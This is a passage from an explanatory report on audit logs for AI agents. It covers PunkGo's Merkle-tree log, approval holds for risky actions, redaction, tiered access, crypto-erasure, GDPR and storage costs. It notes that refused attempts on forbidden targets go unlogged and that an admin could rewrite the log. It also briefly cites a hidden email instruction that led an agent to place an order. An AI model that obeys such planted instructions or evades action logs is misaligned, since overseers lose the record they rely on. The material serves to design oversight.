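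Leaving the logs with companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) warns that AI tools' records of people's questions and reasoning are natural targets for *reverse warrants*, in which police start from a place or a search term and ask for data on everyone who matches. People in private lawsuits may be able to demand the records too, so a company that keeps every conversation to explain its agent's conduct may have to give one to a customer's former spouse.

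### Leaving the log with the user

Google responded to demands for location data by moving users' location history to encrypted storage on their own devices, where Google can't read it (Resch, *Beyond Geofence Warrants*). By July 2025, it had moved or deleted all the location history on its servers. This protects innocent people from mass searches, but it means Google can't help in investigations where the data would be useful.

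In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) proposes that people should be entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of everything AI agents do on their own hardware. Agents submit each action to Zhang's program, PunkGo, which runs on the user's computer. PunkGo checks whether the user has permitted that kind of action, holds risky actions for approval, and logs the rest. This typically takes about a thousandth of a second.

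PunkGo arranges its hashes in a *Merkle tree*, which lets someone prove that one record is genuine without showing the others. With eight records, the program hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four, then two, then a single top hash. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the user shows that record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. Anyone who already has the top hash can redo the calculation to check the record. For a log of 10,000 records, the proof needs 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. Companies could use the same method. The laptop supplier, for example, could prove what its order form contained without revealing its other customers' orders.

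User custody is a problem because the user controls the computer that stores the log. Zhang acknowledges that somebody with full administrative access could stop the program, change the stored records and rebuild the tree. The log therefore protects users from their agents, but it doesn't protect other people whom a user might harm. A person who used an agent for fraud could delete the log. Storing a copy of the top hash elsewhere would make changes to the log detectable, but it couldn't restore the records if the user deleted them.

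PunkGo also leaves out refused actions. In one test, it logged 15 permitted actions but not five attempts to change forbidden system targets. Zhang calls this a deliberate trade-off and says PunkGo could offer users an option to log refusals. An investigator would want refusals logged, since repeated attempts to open a forbidden file may be the first sign of trouble.

A user's log is probably most valuable as a second copy. The Air Canada customer had a screenshot, so he didn't need the airline's records. If companies had to give people a copy of the log of what an agent did for them, more customers would have their own evidence, and investigators would have two records to compare.

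### What to leave out, and who sees the rest

A log can show what an agent did without containing any passwords. Logging software can replace each password with a label such as "password for supplier account" and shorten card numbers to their last four digits. The software has to do this before it writes the entry, because a tamper-evident log is built to resist later removals.

Free text is much harder to clean. Suppose a company's agents make 500,000 tool calls a day, 1% of the records contain a secret, and a filter catches 99% of those. The log would still gain 50 secrets a day, or about 9,000 in six months. A stricter filter would remove more secrets but also more evidence. If a hidden instruction in an email caused the laptop order, a filter that deleted the email's text would also delete the record of that instruction.

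One solution is to keep a plain action log, and to store the full text separately in encrypted form with stricter access. The tiers might look like this:

| Material | Who may read it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Times, actions, amounts and task codes | The company's reviewers and auditors | Routine work |
| Messages and tool results from one task | A regulator, or the other side in a dispute | A written request that names the task |
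| Everything the model read, reasoning traces, people's identities | A named investigator | A court order, or approval by two senior people |

The system should also record each time someone reads a log. In the laptop dispute, the buyer could see how the supplier's agent handled T-88 but not the prices it offered to anyone else.

### Deleting a record without breaking the log

European companies have to keep some logs for a minimum time without keeping personal data for too long. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets companies keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. People can ask a company to erase their data, though it may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. A company could reasonably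 delete most full-text records soon after the minimum period and keep only those involved in a dispute or investigation.

Zhang argues that the GDPR mostly wouldn't apply to a person's own log, because the regulation exempts household activities and the data are the user's own. The exemption may well hold for purely personal use, but an agent that sorts someone's inbox also records what other people wrote, so the data aren't only the user's. A self-employed accountant who used such an agent for clients' emails couldn't claim the exemption.

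Deleting an entry from a hash chain or Merkle tree normally makes the log fail its checks. Zhang suggests *crypto-erasure* as a solution, though PunkGo doesn't yet include it. A company using this method encrypts each person's entries with a separate key and calculates the hashes from the encrypted text. When a job applicant's data are due for deletion, the company destroys that applicant's key, which makes the entries unreadable but leaves the hashes matching. A company could abuse this by destroying the key to embarrassing evidence, so it should have to log who destroyed each key and why, and an outsider should hold a spare key during any dispute.

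### The bill, and who gets it

Storage is fairly cheap. The example here is a company with 1,000 agents that each make 500 tool calls a day. The last column assumes storage costs $25 per terabyte a month.

| Size of each record | Data per day | Data after six months | Monthly storage bill by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobytes (action log) | 2.5 gigabytes | About 460 gigabytes | About $11 |
| 50 kilobytes (with reasoning traces) | 25 gigabytes | About 4.6 terabytes | About $114 |

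The software would need more attention than the disks. Zhang gave up on testing PunkGo with 100,000 entries because each new entry took longer to add as the log grew. This company would reach 100,000 entries in less than five hours. Zhang suggests loading the hashes in smaller batches, so the limit seems to come from the prototype rather than the idea.

A central database for 10,000 companies of this size would take in 25 terabytes a day, or 250 with reasoning traces, and somebody would have to decide how to divide the bill. That argument can last a long time, as it has with the CAT. A court threw out the CAT's funding model mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The interim replacement keeps the same three-way split. If companies kept their own logs, each would pay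 for its own and probably pass some of the cost on to its customers.

A small company with five agents would produce less than five gigabytes of action logs a year, which would fit on a phone. Setting up redaction, controlling access and answering requests would be the problem, because that work doesn't shrink with the number of agents. If it took $20,000 of staff time a year regardless of company size, it would cost the small company $4,000 per agent, compared with $20 per agent at a company with 1,000 agents.

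Most small companies would therefore rent logging from whoever supplies their agents. That is sensible, but one supplier could hold the logs of thousands of companies. This would carry the same theft risk as a central database, with fewer public rules. The supplier might also be to blame when an agent goes wrong, which would give it a reason to edit the logs. A rule could let small companies use such a service if they hold the encryption keys themselves and the service anchors its hashes with another party.
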